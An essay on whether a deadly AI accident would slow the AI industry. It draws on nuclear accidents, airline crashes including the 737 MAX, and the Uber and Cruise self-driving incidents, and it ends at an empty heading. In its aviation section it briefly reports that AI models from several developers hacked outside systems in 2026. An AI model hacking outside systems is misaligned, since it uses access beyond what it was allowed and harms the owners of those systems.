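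Borrowing also became expensive. Interest rates peaked at about 20% between 1979 and 1981, which especially hurt nuclear plants because they cost so much to build and earn nothing until they open. A dollar borrowed at the start of a ten-year project grows to a debt of $1.63 at 5% interest, but $4.05 at 15%. A 1978 law also opened electricity generation to independent companies. Investors in these new markets had to bear the risk of an overpriced or abandoned plant, which utilities could previously pass on to their customers.

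Nuclear power had met public resistance before Three Mile Island. Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects* describes a Wisconsin reactor that state regulators refused to approve in 1974 because of weak demand and public opposition. That year, Georgia Power cancelled two reactors, citing opposition from citizens and changes in regulation. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama further damaged the industry's reputation.

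Hultman and Koomey conclude that these other causes together did more than the accident to prevent new orders, though they don't claim to know exactly how much each contributed. If orders would have stayed low anyway, preventing the accident would have saved much less of the nuclear programme than people usually assume when they cite the accident as a warning for AI.

### Plants caught half built

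The accident probably did more harm to reactors already under construction. Utilities often started building with as little as 10% of the design finished. If the regulator then introduced a new safety rule, engineers had to change the design, and workers might have to rebuild parts they had already finished. Meanwhile, the utility owed interest on everything it had borrowed. At 15% interest, a two-year delay adds about $320 million to a debt of $1 billion, not counting the cost of the new work. The same rule would have cost far less if the regulator had introduced it before construction began.

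*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) describes a general problem with building reactors. Regulators can't promise to keep the requirements fixed, because they and the public can still raise objections after a plant is approved. Some investors therefore abandon projects after spending billions on them. In 2017, nearly four decades after Three Mile Island, two utilities in South Carolina gave up on a pair of unfinished reactors following long delays and cost overruns.

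Construction times fit this explanation. The fastest American plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. The shortest construction time rose sharply for plants begun in 1973 and 1974, then fell for later ones. Hultman and Koomey suggest that the 1973 and 1974 plants were too far along to alter easily when the rules changed, while builders could more easily adapt the newer ones. They call this evidence suggestive but not conclusive, partly because some utilities had deliberately slowed construction when demand weakened.

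Construction costs were already rising steeply before the accident. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that they rose by 190% over the period covered by the 48 reactors that utilities began from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. Costs then rose further, from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the accident, according to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, which takes the figures from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016).

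In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus blames the accident for much of this. He writes that delays and costs soared for the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet, and that the country stopped building reactors as a result. But utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the accident, which counts against his claim that it ended construction. He may well be right that it raised costs and delays at the unfinished plants, but this is hard to test because the new rules applied across the country, so researchers have no obvious group of unaffected American reactors for comparison.

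The cost figures are also disputed. Lovering and colleagues use "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the reactor were built in one night. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objects to this. Leaving out interest hides much of what a delay costs, whether an accident, weak demand or bad management caused it.

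*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares construction costs across American states. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants didn't. If these states were just expensive places to build, their coal plants should have cost more too. Local opposition therefore seems to have raised the cost of building nuclear plants, although this comparison can't show how much of that opposition was due to Three Mile Island.

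### France kept building

France kept building the same type of 900-megawatt reactor through the late 1970s and early 1980s, and Pielke calls its construction times remarkably consistent. American plants completed in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build, but those of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200. By 1985 France had 43 working reactors, more than any country except the United States.

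France kept building reactors even though its public also knew about Three Mile Island, so news of a frightening accident wasn't enough to stop a nuclear programme. France's state-owned electricity company and standard reactor design made its programme easier to protect from changes in the market or in the rules. French opponents of nuclear power also lacked a strong ally among the political parties, whereas in West Germany the Green Party took up the cause.

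Lovering and colleagues collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder trends outside the United States, but Koomey and colleagues accuse them of ignoring problems with the French data. Hultman and Koomey point out that Britain, France and Germany had rising costs and delays without an accident like Three Mile Island. This is some evidence against blaming the accident for everything that went wrong in the United States, although France completed far more of its programme than the United States did.

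### What Chernobyl did to construction

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned, releasing radioactive material for about nine days. It was a much worse accident than Three Mile Island, and Makarin and colleagues tried to measure its effect on nuclear power. They used data from 34 countries that had built nuclear plants at some point and estimated an equation of this form:

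*y*ᵢₜ = *β* × *Post*ₜ + controls + *γ*ᵢ + error.

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the change in the number of working reactors in country *i* in year *t*. *Post*ₜ is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before it, and *γ*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences between countries. *β* is the average change in yearly growth after the accident.

In the simplest version, *β* is about −0.3, so each country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year. It is about −0.7 for democracies and close to zero for other countries, although those countries also show a fall of about 0.3 after adjusting for national income. Multiplying the overall figure by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors, nearly as many as the 441 in operation worldwide. This total depends heavily on which estimate is used. The income-adjusted overall *β* of −0.68 would give about 880 missing reactors.

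The larger problem is that every country is in the "after" group from 1986 onwards, so the equation can't separate the effect of Chernobyl from that of anything else that changed around then. The researchers also count working reactors, and utilities had ordered many of these more than a decade earlier. No American reactor received a construction permit between 1980 and 2003, so the American fleet would have stopped growing once builders finished the existing projects, even if Chernobyl had never exploded.

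Chernobyl can't explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, because they had ordered none for more than seven years before the accident, though it may have made them less likely to start again. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) uses the same data to argue that Three Mile Island had "very little effect on construction" and that Chernobyl ended it in the United States, but this argument confuses finishing plants with starting them.

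The effect on countries that were still planning reactors may have been larger. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which fits the problem of changing rules. But the Kennan Institute notes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory than some others. Ukraine, for example, still gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power.

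More detailed evidence from Makarin and colleagues suggests that the Chernobyl accident helped competitors who already wanted nuclear power to fail. In the US Congress, donations from fossil fuel companies were associated with more votes against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but not before it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions gave more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions didn't.

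Not building these plants may have shortened many lives. Using satellite data, the researchers found that opening a nuclear plant reduced airborne particles in the nearest city by more than 15%. They estimate that each additional plant would save about 816,000 years of life, and that the missing plants would have saved 318 million. They warn against taking this total literally because their pollution data begin in 2001. The total also depends on the doubtful figure of 389 missing reactors. Even if far fewer plants were missing, the extra air pollution could still have killed more people than the accident that prevented them from being built.

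Stopping construction can also make existing technology less safe. After Chernobyl, democracies kept old reactors running to meet demand, and the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Older reactors tend to have more accidents, and the newest designs are much less likely to melt down. A halt to new AI models could have a similar effect if companies kept using old models with weaker safeguards, although developers can often update the safeguards around a model without replacing it.

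### Hostages of each other

After Three Mile Island, American operators realised that an accident at one careless plant could lead politicians to shut down all the others. They described themselves as "hostages of each other", which the political scientist Joseph Rees later used as a book title. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant and compare it with the industry's best practice. Detailed results stay confidential, but the chief executives learn how their plants rank, and the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses that plant puts at risk.

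This arrangement addresses the free-rider problem that AI developers also have. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation, and would like AI developers to share an insurer that could also check on them. Peer inspection would be harder in AI because developers compete directly and guard their methods. Most American utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing other utilities how they ran their reactors.

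Did the inspections help? One rough measure is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of the most it could generate. The government's figures for the American fleet show no quick improvement:

| Year | Average capacity factor |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 64.5% |
| 1979 | 58.4% |
| 1983 | 54.4% |
| 1987 | 57.4% |
| 1990 | 66.0% |
| 1995 | 77.4% |
| 2002 | 90.3% |

Plants performed worse for several years after the accident, and their average performance didn't pass its 1978 level until 1990. Shutdowns for repairs and new safety equipment may have caused some of the early fall, since they would reduce output even if they made the plants safer. The later improvement was large, but changes other than self-policing contributed to it. Makarin and colleagues cite research showing that deregulation of electricity markets in the late 1990s made nuclear plants more efficient, with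 no detectable loss of safety. Self-policing may well have helped too, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

An industry can grow for a long time after it stops launching new projects. Between 1990 and 2002, the number of operable American reactors fell by eight, but their total electricity output rose 35%. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, Physics Today reports. If an accident halted the training of new AI models, companies could similarly keep finding better ways to use existing ones. Adoption would keep rising even though frontier capability had stopped improving.

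### How reactors differ from AI models

A reactor takes years to build, costs billions of dollars and can't be moved. A developer can train a model in months and copy it to another country even faster. The rules are therefore less likely to change while a model is being trained than while a reactor is being built, and if they do, the developer can revise its plans without tearing out pipes and concrete. Data centres are more like reactors, since they are also expensive buildings that need local permission.

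Utilities could also replace nuclear power with coal or gas, and by 1979 many didn't need another power station of any kind. Frontier AI developers in 2026 have eager customers and investors, so an accident might interrupt their growth only briefly, even if it would have ended a struggling industry. Most of the nuclear evidence is about how many plants a country built, which is more like AI adoption than the capability of the best models. Reactor designs can improve while construction is slow, though engineers have fewer chances to learn from building reactors.

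Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this research is about atomic bombs, arms races and international agreements. Studies that use nuclear power as a guide to domestic safety rules are relatively new, and they mostly ask how to design good regulation, not whether an accident would slow the technology. Hatz lists other differences between AI and nuclear technology that researchers have noticed. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early years. Software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and there is less agreement about AI's dangers than there was about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

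Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. Some researchers suggest controlling advanced chips the way governments control uranium, since chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. This might stop a company from training its next model, but it would do much less to control a model whose weights the company had already released, because anyone who had downloaded them could keep copying them.

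## Air crashes: who loses business and for how long

American nuclear operators feared that an accident at one plant could close all the others. Airlines and aircraft manufacturers seem to have less to fear from each other's accidents. After a crash, some passengers avoid the airline or the type of aircraft involved and book with a rival, which economists call a switching effect. Others decide that flying is more dangerous than they had thought and don't fly, so every airline loses business, which economists call a spillover or contagion. The same crash can cause both, and rivals gain or lose overall depending on which effect is larger.

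### How an event study works

Much of the evidence comes from event studies, which estimate how an event affected a company from how far its share price departed from what the market would predict. Researchers take a period before the event and estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market:

*R*ₜ = *α* + *β* × *M*ₜ + error.

Here *R*ₜ is the percentage change in the share price on day *t*, and *M*ₜ is the change in the whole market. The abnormal return is the actual change minus the change that this equation predicts. Researchers then add up the abnormal returns over a few days.

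Suppose that *α* is 0 and *β* is 1.2, so the shares usually move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. The market happens to fall in the week of an accident:

| Day | Market | Predicted change | Actual change | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| Day of the accident | −2.0% | −2.4% | −6.4% | −4.0% |
| Day after | +0.5% | +0.6% | −0.9% | −1.5% |
| Total | −2.0% | −2.4% | −8.1% | −5.7% |

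The shares lost 8.1%, of which the method attributes 5.7 points to the accident. If a rival's shares had a total abnormal return of +3% over the same days, investors probably expected the rival to gain more from passengers switching to it than it would lose from spillover.

An event study measures what investors expect to happen to profits. It can't show whether a company goes on to build fewer aircraft, and its estimate of the accident's effect also includes any reaction to other important news that comes out on the same days.

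### Investors care about who was at fault

An airline's shares usually fall a little after a crash. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) cites a study by Walker and colleagues of 138 accidents involving American airlines between 1962 and 2003. Within one trading day, the airlines' shares fell by 2.8% on average and the aircraft manufacturers' by 0.8%. More recent accidents may affect share prices less. *Turbulence Ahead?* (Businskyte, 2025), a student thesis, found no significant average reaction to accidents worldwide between 2015 and 2025.

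But an average can mix companies that investors blame with companies they don't. Regulation (1987), a policy magazine, describes a study in which airlines lost 2.4% of their share value, or $7.3 million, per crash caused by pilot error, and had no detectable loss after other crashes. Manufacturers show a similar pattern. Krieger and Chen, whose work Cró and colleagues also review, found that manufacturers' shares quickly dropped by about 0.5% after an accident. The shares kept falling for weeks if the manufacturer might have been at fault, and otherwise recovered. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, put the average loss to a manufacturer at $21.3 million when a fatal crash raised doubts about the aircraft's structure.

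What happens to rivals is harder to measure, because switching and spillover can cancel out. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated them by measuring how far each airline's market overlapped with that of the airline that crashed. In simplified form, they estimated

rival's abnormal return = *a* + *b* × overlap + error.

Passengers can switch only to an airline that competes for their business, so a positive *b* is evidence of switching. A negative *a* means that even airlines with no overlap lose value, which is evidence of spillover. Bosch and colleagues found both effects. To illustrate with invented numbers, if *a* were −0.5% and *b* were 2%, a rival with no overlap would lose 0.5%, one with a 25% overlap would break even, and one with a 50% overlap would gain 0.5%.

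The balance also seems to depend on how many people die. *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?* (Ho, Qiu and Tang, 2013) found that rival airlines' shares rose after crashes with few deaths and fell after large disasters. According to Cró and colleagues' account of this work, the whole industry lost value only when deaths reached double or triple figures. The AI incidents of 2026 were closer to minor crashes than to disasters. If rivals gained from those incidents, or at least didn't suffer, that would be poor evidence about what would happen after an AI accident that killed hundreds of people.

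### How soon passengers come back

Airlines can insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, but not against losing customers. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared passenger numbers after accidents with the numbers expected without them. They found little or no loss of demand before US airline deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of a loss afterwards. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the temporary loss at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. Shareholders lost about $4.5 million on average.

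A loss this small gives an airline little reason to be careful. If a precaution prevents one crash in every 10 million flights, avoiding a $40 million loss of business justifies spending at most $4 a flight on it. Airlines have other reasons to avoid crashes, including regulation and the cost of the aircraft.

Airlines rarely try to win customers by being safer than their rivals. Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that economic theory predicts they should, since a company whose product stands out can avoid a price war. His explanation is that passengers can't tell which airlines are safer than average, so they won't pay more to fly with them. Passengers struggle with this even though crashes are public and airlines have decades of safety records. AI customers have even less information, which makes a race to the top on safety seem less likely.

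Passengers also forgave a type of aircraft quickly. On 25 May 1979, an engine broke off a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 as it left Chicago, and the crash killed all 271 people on board and two on the ground. American regulators grounded the DC-10 for 37 days. Barnett and LoFaso (*After the Crash*, 1983) used airlines' market shares to estimate how many passengers moved to other aircraft, correcting for other changes that could distort a comparison of traffic before and after the crash. They found no sign that people were avoiding the DC-10 when less than a year had passed since the crash.

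Another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989. Barnett, Menighetti and Prete (1992), in *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash*, looked at bookings through travel agencies in five states and found that some travellers did avoid the aircraft in the first few weeks. Both results could be true if passengers stay away for weeks or months and then return. But the manufacturer's troubles can last longer. According to the aviation news site The Air Current, McDonnell Douglas was still suffering badly from the grounding during the year after the DC-10 went back into service.

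### The two 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX was grounded for much longer. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued advice to pilots, and airlines kept flying the aircraft. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing another 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered an automatic anti-stall system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and the United States followed two days later. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after about 20 months.

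Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the grounding of the 737 MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, and it reported its first annual loss in over two decades. A year later it agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Department of Justice, most of which went to airlines. Global Finance's *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model* reports that, within about a week of the second crash, the Indonesian airline Garuda said it would cancel an order for 49 of the aircraft, worth around $5 billion, because passengers were asking about them. In 2019, Boeing lost 87 more orders than it won, while Airbus, its main rival, gained a net 768.

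Companies that depended on Boeing also suffered. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the MAX's fuselage and relied on the MAX for about half its revenue, cut 2,800 jobs in January 2020. Collings, Corbet and colleagues found significant links between Boeing's share price movements and those of airlines with large MAX orders (*The effects of negative reputational contagion on international airlines*). Witting (2020), in a student thesis, found that investors reacted negatively to both airlines and manufacturers after the crashes. But the only manufacturers in the study were Boeing and Airbus, so a large fall in Boeing's share price could pull down the average even if Airbus was unharmed.

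The harm therefore seems to have spread mainly to Boeing's suppliers and customers, while Airbus gained orders. Similarly, a company that builds its products on one AI developer's model could lose business because of an accident at that developer, even as rival developers gain.

### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but investigators found that the bolts meant to hold this "door plug" in place were missing. *Boeing stock plunges* (Cooban, 2024) reported that shares in Boeing and one of its key suppliers fell sharply on the first trading day after the accident. In a later audit of MAX production, Boeing failed 33 of 89 tests.

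Cró and colleagues ran an event study of this failure and seven other dates in the first half of 2024, none of which involved a death. The three-day figures run from the trading day before each event to the day after, and the seven-day figures add four more.

| Manufacturer | Door plug, three days | Door plug, seven days | Average of eight events, three days | Average of eight events, seven days |
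|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −5.95% | −10.95% | −3.69% | −6.30% |
| Airbus | +4.35% | +8.53% | +2.11% | +3.86% |
| Embraer | +1.56% | +2.29% | +2.50% | +3.64% |

Investors expected the other manufacturers to benefit. Airlines as a group showed no significant change, but among the 55 studied, the half with more Boeing aircraft in their fleets lost 1.47% over three days, averaged across the eight events, while the other half gained 1.15%.

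The averages probably exaggerate how much each event mattered. Three of the eight events fell on consecutive trading days in March, so the averages include the share price changes on 8 March three times. The study's statistical tests allow for overlapping events, but they don't remove this repetition from the averages. The result for the door plug is more convincing because no other event overlapped with it.

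The FAA responded by limiting Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, which Catchpole and Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*, call an unprecedented cap. The agency raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. In July it also fully restored Boeing's authority to certify individual MAX aircraft as safe to fly, which it had revoked in 2019, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*. That restriction lasted seven years, although passengers may forget a crash within a year.

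The regulator is no longer the main obstacle to building more aircraft. In September, Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported that a shortage of wings was slowing Boeing's progress towards 737 MAX output of 47 a month. Boeing's 737 deliveries totalled 367 in the first nine months of 2026, about 41 a month, and the company doesn't expect to show that it can sustain 47 until 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Boeing Delays Stable 737 Output at 47 a Month Into 2027* (2026). Boeing wants to reach 52 a month in the second half of that year, but first it has to complete an FAA audit of its new production line in Everett, Washington, which was still under way in late November, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

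Boeing was building 52 of its 737s a month in 2018. If it meets its target, it will have taken about nine years to return to that rate, though the pandemic and a 2024 strike caused part of the delay. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report linking Boeing's past quality problems to raising production too quickly, which suggests that rushing lost the company more time than it could have saved.

New versions of the MAX also arrived late. The FAA approved the smallest, the MAX 7, in August 2026 after years of delay, according to AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). It approved the largest, the MAX 10, in October after extensive safety reviews, as OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reports. These delays resemble a delayed AI model release more than the production cap does, because they kept improved designs from customers. But both versions were variants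 of an existing aircraft, so the delays are weak evidence of whether the crashes slowed research into better aircraft.

### Did Airbus build the missing aircraft?

Boeing's and Airbus's own figures for commercial aircraft deliveries suggest that Airbus mostly didn't make up for Boeing's losses. If it had, those losses would have mattered less to airlines.

| Year | Boeing | Airbus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
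| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 1,606 |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 1,243 |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 723 |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 1,263 |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 1,114 |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 1,393 |

Boeing delivered 426 fewer aircraft in 2019 than in 2018, while Airbus delivered 63 more, equal to about 15% of Boeing's drop. In 2024, Boeing's deliveries fell by 180 and Airbus's rose by 31, or about 17% of the drop. Airbus probably gained even less from Boeing's decline than these percentages suggest, because it had planned to increase production anyway. It already had years of orders to fill, and a manufacturer can't quickly add factories, trained workers and engines.

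The drop in deliveries also exaggerates how much production fell in 2019. Boeing kept building the MAX while it was grounded, and by the end of the year it had about 400 finished aircraft in storage (Fortune, 2019), so most of the missing deliveries were only delayed. Boeing stopped building the MAX in January 2020 and started again in May, but by then the pandemic had sharply reduced air travel. From then on, we can't tell from these totals how many aircraft went unbuilt because of the crashes.

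Customers didn't abandon Boeing for long. In 2025 it won more net orders than Airbus for the first time since 2018, and by September 2026 its customers were waiting for more than 6,300 aircraft, more than ten years' production at its 2025 rate. The head of its commercial aircraft business told reporters that summer, "Demand is not our issue." Many airlines may have stayed because switching to Airbus would have meant joining the back of its queue. This would also help explain why investors valued Airbus more highly after the door-plug failure, since it could charge more for its aircraft even without building more of them.

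If Boeing stops production, the industry builds fewer aircraft unless Airbus builds more. In frontier AI, a close rival can keep progress going without replacing any of the failed company's output. Spare capacity matters more for adoption than for progress, because a rival would need enough chips to serve the customers who switched. It might find them fairly quickly, since a data centre that runs one company's models can also run another's, whereas Boeing's factories can't build an Airbus.

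### What keeps the blame on one company

Investigators traced both MAX crashes to one anti-stall system and found that the door plug failed because of work done at Boeing's factory. These findings gave regulators something specific to fix and airlines a reason to trust other aircraft. AI developers can rarely identify such a specific cause for a model's bad behaviour, but it is easier when the fault lies in the systems around the model, such as a badly configured test environment. An accident with such a clear cause would be more likely to affect only one company.

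Airbus also benefited because its aircraft didn't use Boeing's anti-stall system. Cró and colleagues note that rivals tend to lose more when they are similar to the company that failed, which researchers call "guilt by association". Frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways, and in 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hacked outside systems. If one developer's model caused a disaster, the others would find it hard to argue that theirs couldn't do the same.

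Customers can switch suppliers more easily in AI than in aviation. An airline that changes manufacturer may wait years for its aircraft and then has to retrain its pilots, while a business can often move to another AI model within days. This would help rivals gain from an accident if customers blamed only one developer, much as Waymo kept operating its self-driving cars after its rival Cruise lost its permits. It wouldn't help them if customers or the government stopped trusting all AI developers.

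Aviation also has investigators whom most people trust. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the manufacturers and the FAA, and it publishes its findings. Its independence is especially valuable when people doubt the regulator, as many did after learning how much of the MAX's certification the FAA had left to Boeing employees. Frontier AI has no established equivalent, and the developers were the main source of information about several of the incidents in 2026.

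Frontier AI clearly meets only one of these four conditions, the one about switching. A deadly AI accident is therefore more likely to cause an industry-wide slowdown than the MAX crashes were. An independent investigator could reduce that risk by establishing the cause of an accident, even if it prevented none. Cró and colleagues cite research on aircraft engine manufacturers, whose shares fell by an average of 1.64% in the day after an accident. The researchers thought this happened because blame spreads widely until someone establishes the true cause.

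## Self-driving cars: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison than aircraft, because an AI system does the driving and has already killed and injured people in public. Uber and Cruise, two of the leading American developers, each had a serious accident and later gave up the business. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had accidents that were less serious and kept growing.

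Taking cars off the road can slow a developer's research as well as its service. Better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which provides data for improving the software further, but Narayanan notes that safety limits how much driving a developer can add at each step. A company that can't drive on public roads loses much of this data, although it can still use simulators and test tracks.

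### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to intervene. She had been streaming a television show on her phone.

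The investigators also criticised Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked its recordings of operators to see whether they were watching the road. After the crash, it put the second operator back and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

Uber stopped testing everywhere, and in May it closed its Arizona programme for good, as Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reported. It returned to public roads on 20 December, nine months after the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber is testing self-driving cars on city streets again* (2018). By the arithmetic used earlier, a precaution that cut the chance of such a crash by 10 percentage points would have saved Uber time on average if it delayed the company by less than about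 four weeks. Putting a second person in each car would probably have saved time on this basis.

Some of Uber's rivals also stopped testing, at least two of them for much less time than Uber. Boston asked the start-ups nuTonomy and Optimus Ride to suspend their trials while the city reviewed their safety procedures, and cleared them to resume after just over a week, according to CBS News' *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston*. Toyota halted its tests on American public roads because it thought the crash might upset its test drivers, a spokesman told The Japan Times (2018). It kept testing on closed tracks in the United States and on public roads in Japan, while Ford and General Motors did not change their testing, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars*. The chipmaker Nvidia also suspended its tests, and a Hyundai executive promised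 more caution, The Drive reported.

Boston's request is a rare example of a government restricting developers that had done nothing wrong. Arizona's response was weaker. The state had no process for approving tests on safety grounds before the crash, and the NTSB found that it still hadn't begun to develop one when the investigation ended in November 2019. The board's chairman planned to tell senators he was worried about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). But the board can only make recommendations, so it can't order anyone to stop testing.

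Some people thought the damage to the industry was much larger. Crooted Timber's *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020), by a blogger whose optimistic predictions about self-driving cars had failed, blamed the missed deadlines mostly on a few well-known deaths. All but one of those deaths involved Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision. Blame may well have spread from Autopilot to driverless cars, but the technology had also turned out to be harder than almost everyone expected, and developers whose cars had killed nobody missed their deadlines too.

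### Why Uber sold its self-driving unit

Uber gave the unit to Aurora, a smaller rival, in December 2020. It also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber sells its self-driving vehicles arm* (2020). Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) reported that the deal valued the unit at about $4 billion, 45% less than a year earlier.

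It is hard to blame the crash for the whole fall in the unit's value. In 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, Toyota and the car-parts maker Denso invested $667 million in the unit and the SoftBank Vision Fund invested $333 million, valuing it at $7.25 billion, according to the law firm Debevoise (2020). Toyota invested even though it had paused its own tests because of the crash. The unit lost almost half its value after that, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for Uber's ordinary rides and the company badly needed to cut its losses.

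The work also continued at Aurora after the sale. Uber's engineers and investors received shares in Aurora, which became a larger competitor to Waymo. The nine-month halt delayed Uber, but the later sale probably slowed the industry much less than the loss of a leading developer would suggest.

### What Cruise didn't tell regulators

General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Days later, a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle, and the state had Cruise halve its fleet in the city. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* described the collision as a sign of problems to come for AI products in public.

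On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi's software then misclassified the accident as a side collision and made the car pull over, dragging her another 20 feet and causing severe injuries (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise met regulators and city officials the next day. It tried to show them a 45-second video that included the dragging, but nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In three meetings, internet problems kept officials from seeing the whole video, according to Luu's summary of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Some employees already knew about the dragging but hadn't told the colleagues who were briefing regulators. Those colleagues found out "on the fly" as they watched the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report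 on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. One reason was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide. The chief executive and another co-founder resigned in November, and in December the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, SiliconANGLE (2024) reports. Cruise put some cars back on the road in 2024 with human drivers. It never resumed driverless rides, and in December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding them.

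### Collision, concealment or cost?

More than the injury contributed to the end of Cruise. Uber was testing again within nine months after its car killed someone with no other driver involved, whereas Cruise's driverless service never returned after its car injured someone a human driver had already hit. Only Cruise had withheld information from regulators about what its car did. Two accidents in different states are weak evidence, but they suggest that withholding this information turned a temporary stop into a much longer one.

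Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is disputed. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that it did, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report contained nothing about GM's internal discussions. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the accident and agreed to pay $500,000.

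Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than any fine, because it couldn't improve or sell its driverless service without driving. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. Both sums were small next to the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company.

GM gave other reasons for leaving, saying that expanding a robotaxi business would take too much time and money and that competition was increasing. Those reasons are plausible on their own, since Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable accident. Yet Cruise's halt made both problems worse. Waymo was providing roughly 10,000 rides a week when Cruise stopped, and more than 150,000 by the time GM gave up. Cruise would have had to spend more to catch up, using software that had failed to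 recognise a person under the car.

Most likely, the accident exposed weaknesses in Cruise's technology, Cruise lost its permits because it was not candid with regulators, and GM, its owner, decided to leave because of the lost year and because it had other uses for its money. GM might have left eventually anyway. Better safety work would have helped with the first two problems, and some of it would have been simple, such as making sure that the people briefing regulators knew what had happened.

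### Does the safest company win?

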